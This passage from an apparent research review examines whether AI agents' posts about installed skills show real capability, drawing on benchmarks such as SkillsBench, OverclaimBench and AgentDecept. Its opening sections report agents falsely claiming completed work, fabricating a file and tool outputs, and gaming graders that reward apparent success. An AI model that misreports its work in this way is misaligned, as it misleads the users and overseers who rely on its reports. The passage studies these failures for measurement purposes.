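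A model with access to a log can still misjudge claims, though. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whether agents' actions supported their claims. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 37 of the 63 that hand coding had rejected, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A model that screens forum posts has no log and can judge only by the wording, which is what misled Advani's judges.

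### Why do agents overclaim?

One proposed cause of false reports is training that rewards agents for appearing to succeed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. If the grader checks only the final report, or checks the work superficially, falsely claiming to have finished a task can score as well as finishing it, and takes less effort. Admitting failure may score worse than either. Training then makes convincing reports more likely, whether or not the agent did the work.

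According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but they were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. Perhaps a model that learns to admit that a task is impossible doesn't also learn to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have done.

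*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark by Zhang, Yan and colleagues, also gives an example of the incentive to make false reports. An agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created its own file under the original name, sent it, and reported that it had forwarded the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for task completion, so a developer who used that score in training would reward the fabrication.

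Smyth and colleagues offer goal misgeneralisation as an alternative. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did what it reported, training could not distinguish a model that aims to finish the work from one that aims to report finished work, because both would behave identically. The difference would appear only after training, on tasks long enough to make finishing hard. The researchers didn't test either explanation, and the evidence on difficulty is mixed. They cite METR's finding that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks, but in AppWorld false success made up 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest.

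A simpler explanation for some false reports is that the model may be writing down what normally happens in such a task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. In the proof review, Smyth and colleagues similarly found that agents that approved a faulty proof had restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form.

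How much agents overclaim in public posts may depend on why they overclaim. If they have learned to satisfy a grader at the end of a task, the habit may be weaker when they write for a forum. If they tend to describe what was supposed to happen rather than what did, they could overclaim in anything they write about their work.

### Do the findings apply to public posts?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns agents reporting to a user on a task they have just attempted. Posts on Moltbook have other readers, who aren't waiting to accept the work. The agent can also choose its subject, so Wren could write about a booking that went well and leave out the unfinished timetable. That kind of choice would make false claims rarer in posts than in reports, but the lack of anyone who can check might make them more common.

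Agents also make false claims outside their final reports to users, including to other people. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents on office tasks by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. One agent emailed a new employee that the staff handbook was attached, though it had attached nothing and had noted two steps earlier that it would not be able to. Another wrote that it could see a flight confirmation while the browser still showed the payment page, then entered both flights in a calendar. These are individual cases, however, and both agents were still carrying out a user's task.

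An overclaim can also reach a post through the agent's memory. When an OpenClaw agent posts at a check-in, its input may no longer include the afternoon's tool results, so it may rely on the notes it wrote at the time. If Wren wrongly noted that it moved all 30 lessons, it will probably repeat the error to any audience, without intending to impress anyone. This follows from how the software works, but none of these studies measured how often such notes are wrong.

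Most of the overclaims in these studies exaggerate the extent or result of real work. For example, the reviewers had opened some of the files, and the agent that failed to create the database tables had edited the code. If posts are similar, "I moved the lessons with my calendar skill" is better evidence that Wren used the skill than that the lessons are in the right place. But in one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent invented tool outputs and return numbers after its real requests had failed.

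The rate of false reports can vary widely between sets of tasks, so a researcher has no basis for reducing a count of success posts by any one study's figure, such as the 37% that Yang and colleagues found in coding reports. On *AgentDecept*, where something in each task puts pressure on the agent, the share of runs with a misleading report ranged from 24.84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 1.73% for GPT-6 Astra and 0% for Claude Opus 5. But Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench. A correction would require comparing a sample of posts with the logs of the agents that wrote them, and none of these studies did that.

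## Does having a tool mean using it, and using it well?

Suppose Wren truthfully posts that it has installed a calendar skill. The file is in the right folder and the calendar tool works. When a parent next asks to move a lesson, Wren may still not load the skill. It may load the skill but ignore the instructions, or follow them and do no better than it would without them. Several research groups have measured these steps, mostly in laboratory tests, where they can give an agent the same task with and without a skill.

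### How an agent decides to load a skill

An agent normally chooses a skill before reading it. The harness puts the name and a short description of each installed skill into the model's input. When a request arrives, the model uses these to decide whether any skill is relevant. If it picks one, it makes a tool call that returns the body of the skill's file. The body contains the procedure, which can't affect what the agent does until then.

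A poor description can therefore make a good skill useless. If the description of Wren's skill reads "Manages studio timetables", the model may not connect it with a message asking to push Tuesday's lesson back. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 26.4% of skills sampled from public GitHub repositories had no description that could guide the choice. Gao and colleagues also tested 600 skills and excluded 64 because their original descriptions didn't get an agent to load them.

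Installing more skills also makes it harder for the model to find the right one. According to *@skills*, each description adds 50 to 280 tokens to every message, and an agent can match requests reliably only with fewer than 100 descriptions. That limit is an inference from research on long inputs, and the paper promotes a protocol that reduces the need to install skills. But its point about missed matches doesn't depend on the exact limit. When the model overlooks a skill, it does the work some other way and nobody sees an error. Wren could have the calendar skill for months without ever loading it, and Ines might not find out.

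### How often agents load the skills they have

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents loaded skills on 87 tasks from eight fields, including software engineering, finance and natural science. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist at least an hour. Each task came with one or more skills, which the instructions never named. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, and automated tests scored the results. The researchers counted a trial as using a skill if the agent read or invoked any skill supplied for that task.

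GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness Codex loaded a skill in 99.2% of trials, the highest rate. The lowest was 46.4%, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in the open-source harness OpenHands. The average over all 18 combinations of model and harness was about 73%. The table shows six of these combinations, and its last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Harness and model | Loaded a skill | Success, no skills supplied | Success, skills supplied | Success when loaded | Success when not loaded |
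|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 46.8% | 66.5% | 66.2% | only 2 trials |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.4% | 36.0% | 60.8% | 63.0% | 40% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.2% | 43.0% | 61.2% | 63.9% | 55% |
| OpenHands, Kimi K2.6 | 57.9% | 33.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 49% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 33.8% | 52.8% | 68.7% | 34% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 46.4% | 16.0% | 20.1% | 29.8% | 12% |

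How often an agent uses its skills can depend as much on the harness as on the model. With the same tasks and skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro loaded skills in 90.4% of trials in Google's Gemini CLI but in 54.0% in OpenHands. Moving an agent to a different harness may therefore change how often it uses its skills, even if its skills stay the same.

In 17 of the 18 combinations, agents succeeded more often in trials where they loaded a skill than across all trials where skills were available. The difference was largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands. When it had skills available but loaded none, it succeeded about 34% of the time, almost exactly its rate without skills.

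Kimi K2.6's results show why the success rate after loading skills doesn't measure what loading contributes. Kimi succeeded in about 49% of the trials in which it had skills but didn't load them, compared with 33.4% when it had no skills. Instructions it didn't load are unlikely to have helped that much, so Kimi probably tended to skip the skills on tasks it could already do. If so, the trials with and without loading contain different mixes of easy and hard tasks.

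### An experiment on the choice itself

*Skill Roulette*, by Lee and colleagues, is a registered plan for a study of what makes an agent load a relevant skill. It fixes the comparisons before data collection, so it contains no results. The plan calls for 20,400 trials in four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi), each running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

In a typical trial, the agent has to make a small change to a web server. It has one relevant skill and three irrelevant ones. The trial counts as an invocation only if a tool call returns text from the relevant skill's file, so merely mentioning the skill doesn't count.

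Before the main experiment, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 must load the relevant skill in all 60 trials for each of four tasks. An agent that loaded the skill 95% of the time would have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of passing on any one task. Later failures are therefore unlikely to come from a poor match between task and skill.

The researchers then change one part of the situation at a time. They strip down the skill's name and description in stages, until the name is meaningless and the description reads "None". They add near-duplicate skills, or increase the number of skills to 140. In other trials, they add a note discouraging the use of skills, or an order to use them, which could also make agents load irrelevant ones. One experiment puts all four tasks into a single request. Another tests whether an available skill changes what an agent does even when nobody asked for the action the skill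 describes.

Most conditions have only 10 trials for each task and configuration. Two such conditions will differ significantly only if their loading rates are at least 40 percentage points apart, so smaller effects could easily go undetected. The plan also does not assess task success. Its main outcome is whether the agent opens the skill files, so the files contain only generic instructions.

Loading matters most when a job requires several skills. Lee and colleagues give the example of a job with four independent loading decisions. If the agent has a 60% chance of loading the right skill each time, it loads all four in only about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

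### How much supplied skills help

On average, the skills in *SkillsBench* raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations of model and harness improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

The largest gains came where a skill supplied a specialised procedure that the model didn't reliably use unaided. In one task, agents had to identify flood-risk stations from records of river flow. Without the skill, they tried simple thresholds or unsuitable statistical distributions and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With the skill, which specified the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and gave steps for computing it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. Gains were smaller in software engineering (11.6 points) and mathematics (9.7 points), where models can already use more of the standard methods.

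Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. In some, the skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. In others, it replaced a better approach that the agent would have chosen alone, or directed the agent to software it couldn't debug. The losses were small, at most 7.4 points, and some may be noise because each task had so few trials.

The average gain is probably higher than a typical installation would bring. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Li and colleagues also chose unusually good skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. They acknowledge that this makes their benchmark an optimistic case.

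OpenClaw, the harness that most Moltbook agents use, shows the same dependence on coverage. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu et al., 2026) tested it on 676 tasks on Apple's macOS, such as creating a calendar and adding three events. With Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw completed 73.7% of the tasks, while the same model completed 39.2% in a basic setup that gave it only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

OpenClaw did much better than the basic setup on tasks for which it had a ready-made skill, but for most models it did worse on tasks without one. Fu and colleagues conclude that its advantage comes mainly from the skills. The tasks with skills may also suit OpenClaw's command-line access better, which could explain part of the difference. The InternVL models couldn't use OpenClaw at all because they failed to write tool calls in the format it requires, so installing more skills would not have helped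 them.

### Skills that agents write themselves

Some posts announce a skill the agent built itself. Li and colleagues tested such skills with three combinations of model and harness. In one session, an agent studied a task and wrote skills for it using Anthropic's official skill-writing guide. An agent in a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

All three agents did worse than with no skills. Success rates fell from 43.0% to 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, from 46.8% to 35.5% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, and from 36.0% to 24.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. Skills from the benchmark's contributors had raised the same three agents' success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points.

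The researchers looked for causes in a few runs with especially large differences. Some self-written skills contained mistakes presented as fact. One gave the coordinates in a 3D scan as millimetres, and in two later runs the agent used the skill's script without checking and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The researchers have since changed the test to accept millimetres as well. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one trial, writing the skill sometimes used up the time for the task.

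In 10 of the 12 runs examined in Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the self-written skills. An unread file can't cause an 11-point drop, so if those runs were typical, most of the drop in these two harnesses has some other cause. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents may not use the skills they write than that the skills do harm.

Agents may also use skills often and never write any. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had ten hours per run to train a small language model to do better on a benchmark. The agent had a library of skills about training, including one for creating new skills. It consulted the library an average of 18 times per run for school mathematics, 20 for programming and 60 for competition mathematics, but created no new skill in any run. It also kept a journal of its experiments,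 which may have been an easier place to record what it learned.

Frequent consultation didn't guarantee a large benefit. Without the library, the trained model's average score fell from 77.3% to 73.1% in school mathematics and from 62.8% to 54.5% in programming. Each average comes from only three runs, whose scores typically varied by 4 to 7 points, so chance could account for much of the difference. The agent consulted skills most often in competition mathematics, but even its best run there solved only about one more problem out of 30 than the same agent did without the library, the journal or a second agent to review its results.

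### Retrieving a skill without gaining from it

*Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) separates four steps that a single success rate combines: searching for skills, receiving one, using its content in the answer, and getting the answer right. Cho and Park gave 17 models short programming and mathematics problems and a small library of skills, which were general procedures. The models had to search this library instead of choosing from a list of descriptions, and each successful search added the full text of three skills to the model's input.

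DeepSeek-V3.2 searched for and received skills on 97.5% to 100% of the problems in three sets of 80 programming problems. Only 15% to 19% of all its answers contained a recognisable name or code pattern from a skill, and about 11% to 13% of all its answers both contained one and were correct. Matching patterns is a rough test of whether the model used a skill, because an answer can follow a skill's general advice without repeating its code.

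A correct answer that uses a skill doesn't show that the skill helped, because the model might have been right without it. Cho and Park therefore reran every problem without the search tool. For the problems on which the agent had retrieved a skill, they calculated the net effect as the share it solved only with the tool minus the share it solved only without it. In one set, DeepSeek-V3.2 retrieved a skill on 78 problems and solved 1 of them only with the tool and 19 only without it, a net loss of 23.1 percentage points.

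Some models did gain from having the search tool. Out of 71 programming problems, Qwen3-235B solved 13 only with the tool and 2 only without it, a net gain of 15.5 percentage points.

A simpler comparison can get even the direction of the effect wrong. With the search tool available, Llama 3.3 70B was 14.2 points more accurate on the mathematics problems where it retrieved a skill than on those where it didn't. But it was 39.4 points less accurate than when it answered the same problems without the tool. An operator reading an agent's logs could make the same mistake if the agent tended to look up skills on problems that were already easy for it.

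Much of the harm seems to have come from the search tool and the extra text rather than from bad advice. Qwen2.5-7B never retrieved a skill for the mathematics problems, yet its accuracy fell by 65.8 points when the tool was available. Cho and Park replaced the skills with uninformative filler for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and both models still did worse than without the tool. When a model retrieved a skill and then missed a problem it had solved without the tool, the most common pattern was an answer that made no clear use of the skill.

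These losses don't contradict the gains that Li and colleagues found. *Skill Following* tested models with their reasoning turned off, many of them small or old, on short exercises for which general advice may add little. The agents in *SkillsBench* were newer and had specialised skills for difficult tasks. Whether a skill helps depends on the model, the task and what the skill adds to the model's knowledge, and a post that names the skill may mention none of these.

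### From installation to success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 agents truthfully announce that they have installed a calendar skill, and each then receives one request to move a lesson. The skill still works for 900 of them, while the other 100 have lost access to the calendar it needs but can use another one. Two thirds of the 900, or 600 agents, load the skill, and 70% of those, or 420 agents, move the lesson correctly. The chance that an announcement leads to a success with the skill is therefore 0.9 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 0.42.

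The remaining 400 agents attempt the job without the skill. If 40% of them succeed, that adds 160 successes, for a total of 580. At the same 40% rate, 400 of the 1,000 agents would have succeeded if none had installed the skill, so the installations added 180 successes. Even though every announcement was true, a researcher who counted each one as another agent that could manage a calendar would overestimate the increase more than fivefold.

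The calculation assumes that agents that load the skill would do as well without it as agents that don't load it. Kimi K2.6's results suggest that this assumption can be wrong, since an agent may load skills mainly for requests it finds hard. The skill would then help more than a comparison between the two groups suggests.

Installation is also a poor guide to which agents are more capable. In OpenHands, GPT-5.5 completed 51.5% of the *SkillsBench* tasks without skills, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite completed 20.1% with skills. If an agent on each model posted truthfully about its skills, only the weaker agent would add to the count.

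An agent can also succeed without using the skill it names, for example by writing its own calendar code. If Wren installs a skill on Tuesday and moves a lesson correctly on Thursday, a post that credits the skill will seem plausible even if Wren never opened the skill's file.

Cho and Park found a similar pattern in the cases that looked most like successes for skills. In 13 runs across DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the agent retrieved a skill and solved a programming problem it had failed without the search tool. In 9 of those runs, a language model that reviewed the answers found no clear sign that the agent had used the skill. The models' answers varied from run to run, so the agent may have solved some of these problems just because it had another attempt. To find out whether the calendar skill helps, Ines would have to give Wren the same kinds of request with and without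 the skill, several times each.

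## What can traces show, and where do they mislead?

Ines could run that comparison on her own agent, but a researcher studying thousands of agents has to rely on the traces they leave. Traces such as downloads and changed files don't depend on what an agent decides to write, but each kind covers only part of the path from exposure to continued use. The table lists them from furthest from real use to closest.

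| Trace | Step it records | Who can see it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published skill file | Publication, and sometimes acquisition | Anyone, if the repository is public | Includes copies nobody uses and omits private skills |
| Registry or package download | Acquisition | The registry, which often publishes totals | Includes repeat and automated downloads and omits built-in tools |
| Request received by a server | Exposure on a forum's server, invocation on a tool's server | The server's owner | Several agents can share an address, and one agent can have several |
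| Tool-call log | Invocation | The operator and, in part, the model provider | Includes calls that ran without error but did the wrong thing |
| Change in the environment | Success, if the intended result is known | Whoever controls the account or system | Doesn't identify who made the change, or with which skill |

None of these establishes continued use without repeated traces from the same agent, and most public sources don't identify agents.

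### Skill files as evidence of delegated work

*GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026. GitHub's search counter had estimated about 349,000, less than a tenth of that number. The larger count is still a lower bound, because it excludes private repositories and because GitHub's search omits inactive repositories and most forks (copies of whole projects).

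A count of files is a poor measure of how many skills are in use. In this collection, 50.5% of the files were byte-for-byte copies of another file, which leaves 1,877,981 distinct texts. Many files also sit in large collections, and someone who publishes a catalogue of 500 skills probably doesn't use them all. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found 110,090 skills in 6,876 repositories that were outside its sample from the registry skills.sh. It then excluded every repository with more than 18 skills, which left 5,876 repositories and 23,199 skills, so about 15% of the repositories had held 79% of the skills.

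Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, used the GitSkills collection to study which occupations' tasks people hand over to agents. They argue that a chatbot conversation takes little commitment and may be only an experiment, while someone who writes a skill has specified a procedure for an agent to follow repeatedly. They call this "delegated exposure" and consider it stronger evidence of adoption than a conversation record.

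The researchers could retrieve text for only 1,880,327 of the files, probably because the collection stores the full text once for each group of identical files. They dropped files that had no instructions or a description shorter than 100 characters, which left 1,348,306. Keeping only English descriptions left 1,190,508. They then used a language model to remove skills unrelated to work, and removed duplicate descriptions, which left 887,568.

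This filtering made the set of texts cleaner but removed most of the information about uptake. A skill that 10,000 people copied counts once, the same as a skill that nobody copied. The 887,568 descriptions therefore show the variety of published skills, but not how many agents have each one.

To connect skills with occupations, Lee and colleagues used 17,951 task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Software converted every task and skill description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the researchers could calculate how similar any two were. A task's score is its average similarity to all 887,568 skills, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons lowest, at 0.041.

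Averaging similarity over all skills can hide real delegation. Suppose 1% of the skills fit a task closely, with a similarity of 0.7, and the rest have a similarity of 0.05. The task's score is then 0.057, even though nearly 9,000 skills exist for it. A vaguely worded office task that slightly resembles every skill could score 0.12, about twice as high, even if nobody had written a skill for it.

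The occupations' scores correlated at 0.56 with a measure of how suitable their tasks are for AI to learn, but at only 0.26 with a measure of how much people use Claude for them. Lee and colleagues suggest that people bother to write a skill only where the technology works reliably. The scores may also partly reflect which tasks are worded like a typical skill file. The researchers got similar results with about 53,000 skills from another marketplace, so the pattern isn't unique to GitHub, but that test used the same averaging. They describe the scores as a guide to where early adopters are trying to automate their work, not to where automation has already happened.

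Skill files also stay online after people stop using them. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the editing history of 84,200 skills on GitHub and found that most received little maintenance after their creation. The study included only skills with more than three recorded changes, so a typical skill probably receives even less. A file may go unedited because the skill works well or because its author has abandoned it. Even if the author's agent still has the skill, the agent may seldom load it, as controlled tests have found.

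### What a download records

Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that gives agents access to something, such as a calendar, through one or more tools. A calendar server might offer separate tools for reading, creating and deleting events. Any harness that supports MCP can use the server, so the server's developer doesn't have to adapt it to each harness.

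*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, March 2026) identified 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers. A language model sorted the tools by whether they were for perception (such as searching the web), reasoning (such as running a calculation) or action (such as sending an email). Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Stein estimated usage from monthly download figures for 3,854 of the servers on NPM and PyPI, two registries from which developers install software packages. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of estimated usage between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

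Stein acknowledges that the download data do not show whether an agent ever calls a tool. The data also cover whole servers, so Stein assumes that each installation counts as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose 1,000 people install a server with one search tool, and another 1,000 install a browser server with 19 tools for clicking and typing and one for reading pages. The method counts 21,000 uses, 90% of them actions, even if everyone's agent only searches and reads. The rise to 65% reflects a change in which servers people download, but its size depends partly on how many tools the popular servers contain.

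Downloads can overstate or understate use. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning may download the same server each time, while someone who installs it once and uses it all year adds one download. The figures also leave out cached copies, companies' private copies and servers that agents reach over the internet.

A tool can even disappear from the figures as it becomes more common. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their chatbots in April and August 2025. Stein cites this as evidence that public servers can give early warning of what agents will soon be able to do. But people who switch on a chatbot's built-in calendar tool don't download anything, so they aren't counted.

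Stein checked the download figures against Smithery, a registry that counts uses of MCP servers, including remote ones. Software and IT tools accounted for 80% of uses on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads from NPM and PyPI. Stein concludes that the downloads overrepresent developers and may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out. Still, software and IT is far ahead in both sources, so downloads may be adequate for broad comparisons between fields.

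Installation records become less informative as general-purpose tools grow. An agent with a browser tool can book a piano lesson, order groceries or fill in a tax form, and the download is the same in each case. Stein suggests also monitoring published skills, since they describe specific workflows. This would help identify what people want their agents to do, but it would also introduce the weaknesses of skill files. The method would stop working if agents began building their own tools as needed.

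### False downloads and repeated comments

Download counts can also be faked. The technology news site The Stack reports that a security researcher inflated the count for his own ClawHub skill to more than 4,000, and developers in seven countries then downloaded it. The false count led to real downloads, which would remain in the data even if ClawHub deleted every fake one.

Moltbook's comment counts overstate how many agents take part. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that some posts displayed between 43,000 and 113,000 comments. When the security team linked to its own page from the forum, the page received visits from just over 1,000 distinct internet addresses in under a week. The team attributes the high comment counts to agents returning to the same posts and commenting again.

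Zenity Labs calls its figure a lower bound, and it may be a very low one. An agent entered the log only if it came across one of the team's posts and followed the link. Other research on Moltbook found that about 124,000 agents were active in the busiest week. Addresses also don't match agents one to one, because fifty agents on one computer can share an address and an agent on a laptop can have several in a day. The log is good evidence that agents on many machines acted on what they read, but it doesn't show how many agents use the forum.

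Requests to a tool's own server are more useful for measuring ability. Each time Wren moves a lesson, the calendar service receives a request with the account and the time. The service could measure continued use by counting how many accounts make such requests every week. However, it may not be able to distinguish Wren from Ines or from an ordinary scheduling program that uses the same account. Tools that run entirely on an operator's computer don't send requests to an outside server.

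### What model providers learn from tool calls

A model provider that runs the model on its own systems can see some of what happens on operators' computers, because tool calls and their results pass through those systems.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through the company's public API, which developers use to build on its models. Claude classified each call. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. In Stein's data, software and IT made up 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. The comparison is rough because the categories and customers differ, but it illustrates how much the apparent dominance of software depends on whether researchers count tools, downloads or calls.

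Anthropic can't reliably tell which API calls belong to the same session, so it counted calls rather than agents. This gives more weight to work that requires many calls. If one agent makes 200 calls while editing a program and ten agents each make two calls to move a lesson, programming accounts for 91% of the calls but only 9% of the agents. Scheduled activity also adds to the count. One group of calls in the sample consisted of routine status checks during agents' periodic check-ins.

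A call may also be part of a simulation. Anthropic couldn't determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests. A provider can therefore have a complete record of a call without knowing whether it affected anything outside a test.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its own coding program, Claude Code. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and classified the work. The researchers then compared its labels with telemetry, the data that the program records automatically, such as the number of lines changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. The telemetry shows that an agent changed something, but not whether the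 new code worked.

The researchers measured success with a looser and a stricter test. A session passed the looser test if a model judged from the transcript that the user had at least partly achieved their goal. The stricter test, "verified success", required the model to judge the session fully successful and at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions with novices passed the looser test 77% of the time and the stricter one 15% of the time. For users with at least intermediate expertise, the rates were 91–92% and 28–33%. The choice of test therefore affected the success rate much more than the user's expertise did.

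Even the stricter test depends partly on what people write. In sessions that produced code, managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers. Anthropic notes that managers may be better at directing an agent, but may also be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for. An agent can do equally good work for a quiet user and have fewer verified successes.

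Anthropic doesn't know whether anyone went on to use the code. The study also excludes non-interactive use, in which agents work without a person taking part in the session. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity, and it is closer to what an OpenClaw agent does at a scheduled check-in.

Logs of use can also understate ability, because they record only what people ask an agent to do. In January 2026, only one in a thousand of Claude Code's turns lasted more than about 45 minutes. Anthropic contrasts this with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and infers that its models could handle more freedom than people give them. The comparison is weak evidence for this, as the company partly concedes, because the 45 minutes is time the agent spent running, while METR's five hours is the time a human would need.

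Outsiders can read Anthropic's methods and totals, but they can't draw a new sample, relabel the calls or test a different definition of success. If Claude consistently misclassifies some kind of work, the error will affect every published figure for that work. Privacy rules prevented even Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The studies also cover only one provider, so if Ines moved Wren to another company's model, Wren would seem in the data to have stopped using its calendar.

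### Chat logs with missing tool calls

Independent researchers can study sessions that developers publish, but these records may lack the tool calls or project files that the conversation refers to. For example, if a log omits tool calls and the agent Wren writes "Done, the lesson is now on Thursday", the log looks the same whether or not Wren changed the calendar. A researcher who trusts the message may count a success that never happened, but treating the missing call as proof that Wren did nothing may lead them to mark a true report as false.

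Tang and colleagues encountered this problem in their study of coding sessions. A language model first extracted 29,896 episodes in which an agent seemed to have failed its user, but only 53.9% passed a second check. In a sample of 100, the researchers had found two recurring errors. In one, the model flagged behaviour that hadn't bothered the developer. In the other, it attributed a failure to the agent when the log lacked the files or tool calls needed to judge it. Missing records therefore explain some of the rejected episodes, though these findings don't show how many.

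The researchers couldn't determine the cause of 26.85% of the remaining episodes, and the share was 48.17% for episodes in which an agent had misreported its work. They recommend recording more than the conversation, such as snapshots of the project's state.

Even a complete log of tool calls may not show whether a change lasted. Tang and colleagues cite a study of the SWE-chat collection in which only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the final saved versions. A count of editing calls would have included code that someone later deleted or replaced.

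### Comparing a system before and after a task

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) compare a system's state before and after a task instead of relying on logs. They built replicas of four office services, including Google Calendar and Slack, and gave agents 224 tasks in them. In one task, the agent must create a calendar, share it with a colleague, find a time when another colleague is free, add two events and delete an old one.

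Software copies the service's database at the start and the end. Every record has a fixed identifier, so comparing the two copies shows which records the agent added, deleted or changed. The agent passes if it made all the required changes and no others, apart from details such as the time of the last update.

When Wren had to move 30 lessons and moved 22, this comparison would have shown 22 changed records and eight unchanged ones, regardless of what Wren told Ines or what the chat log left out. If Wren had also deleted another pupil's lesson by mistake, the comparison would have shown that too, but a researcher who checked only the 30 lessons would have missed it.

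Many benchmarks instead check whether an agent made an expected series of tool calls. Pysklo and colleagues object that different series can lead to the same result. Wren might find a lesson by the pupil's name or by its date, and either is fine if the lesson ends up at the right time. An agent can also make the expected calls without making the intended change, for instance if the service rejects the last call.

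The comparison is much harder to make for deployed agents. In a replica, only the agent makes changes, and the researchers have specified the correct result in advance. Ines also edits her real calendar, and some parents may cancel lessons themselves, so the difference between Monday's copy and Friday's includes everyone's changes. If Wren signs in with Ines's account, the calendar's history may not show which of them made each edit. The correct result also depends on what the parents asked for, which may be recorded only in their messages.

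Comparing the two copies of the calendar also can't show whether Wren used the skill or its own code. An investigator would need the log to establish that Wren loaded the skill, and the two copies to establish that the lessons moved. Neither would help much with an ability such as giving good advice on practising scales, which leaves only text to compare.

### Privacy and access

The traces that come closest to showing whether an agent succeeded tend to contain the most private information. A download total contains no information about Ines's pupils. A log of Wren's calendar calls contains the names and lesson times of the children whose lessons it moved. Two full copies of the calendar contain the same details for every pupil, including those Wren never dealt with.

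Researchers can remove some identifying information, but they may then be unable to connect mentions with use. Destefanis and colleagues replaced the accounts of people who had edited skill files with irreversible codes. Each code stays the same throughout the dataset, so other researchers can study how much one person contributed without learning who it was. But to check whether an agent that praised a skill on Moltbook also had that skill, a researcher would have to link the forum account to its operator's files, and codes like these are meant to prevent such links.

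Anthropic's privacy rules can also hide new skills. Its analysis of API calls automatically excluded any group of actions that too few customers had performed. This protects customers whose unusual work might identify them, but new skills also start with few users. If the minimum were 50 customers, a skill could spread to 49 without appearing in the results, then seem to arrive all at once. Public posts may be more useful at that stage, since it takes only one agent to announce a new skill.

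Detailed records are easier to get from volunteers, but volunteers are not a random sample. Tang and colleagues studied sessions that developers had chosen to publish, and they warn that this favours early adopters and underrepresents private projects and work inside companies. They didn't republish the raw conversations, although these were already public, and they left quotations out of their main dataset because some projects' licences might not permit copying.

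Lee and colleagues point out that conversation records belong to a few companies, and they prefer public skill files partly because anyone can collect them again later. That makes their results easier to check, but the files contain no record of use. Governments may be able to obtain more data. Stein's monitoring of MCP servers is part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Stein recommends using public data on tools for early questions and adding surveys, interviews and usage data later.

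Operators could also share totals instead of logs. Ines might report that Wren loaded the calendar skill 14 times in a week and changed 12 lessons. These totals would not reveal any child's name, but a researcher would have to trust that the harness had counted correctly. The researcher would also need the calendar to check whether the 12 changes were right.

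## How can a mention count be tested and corrected?

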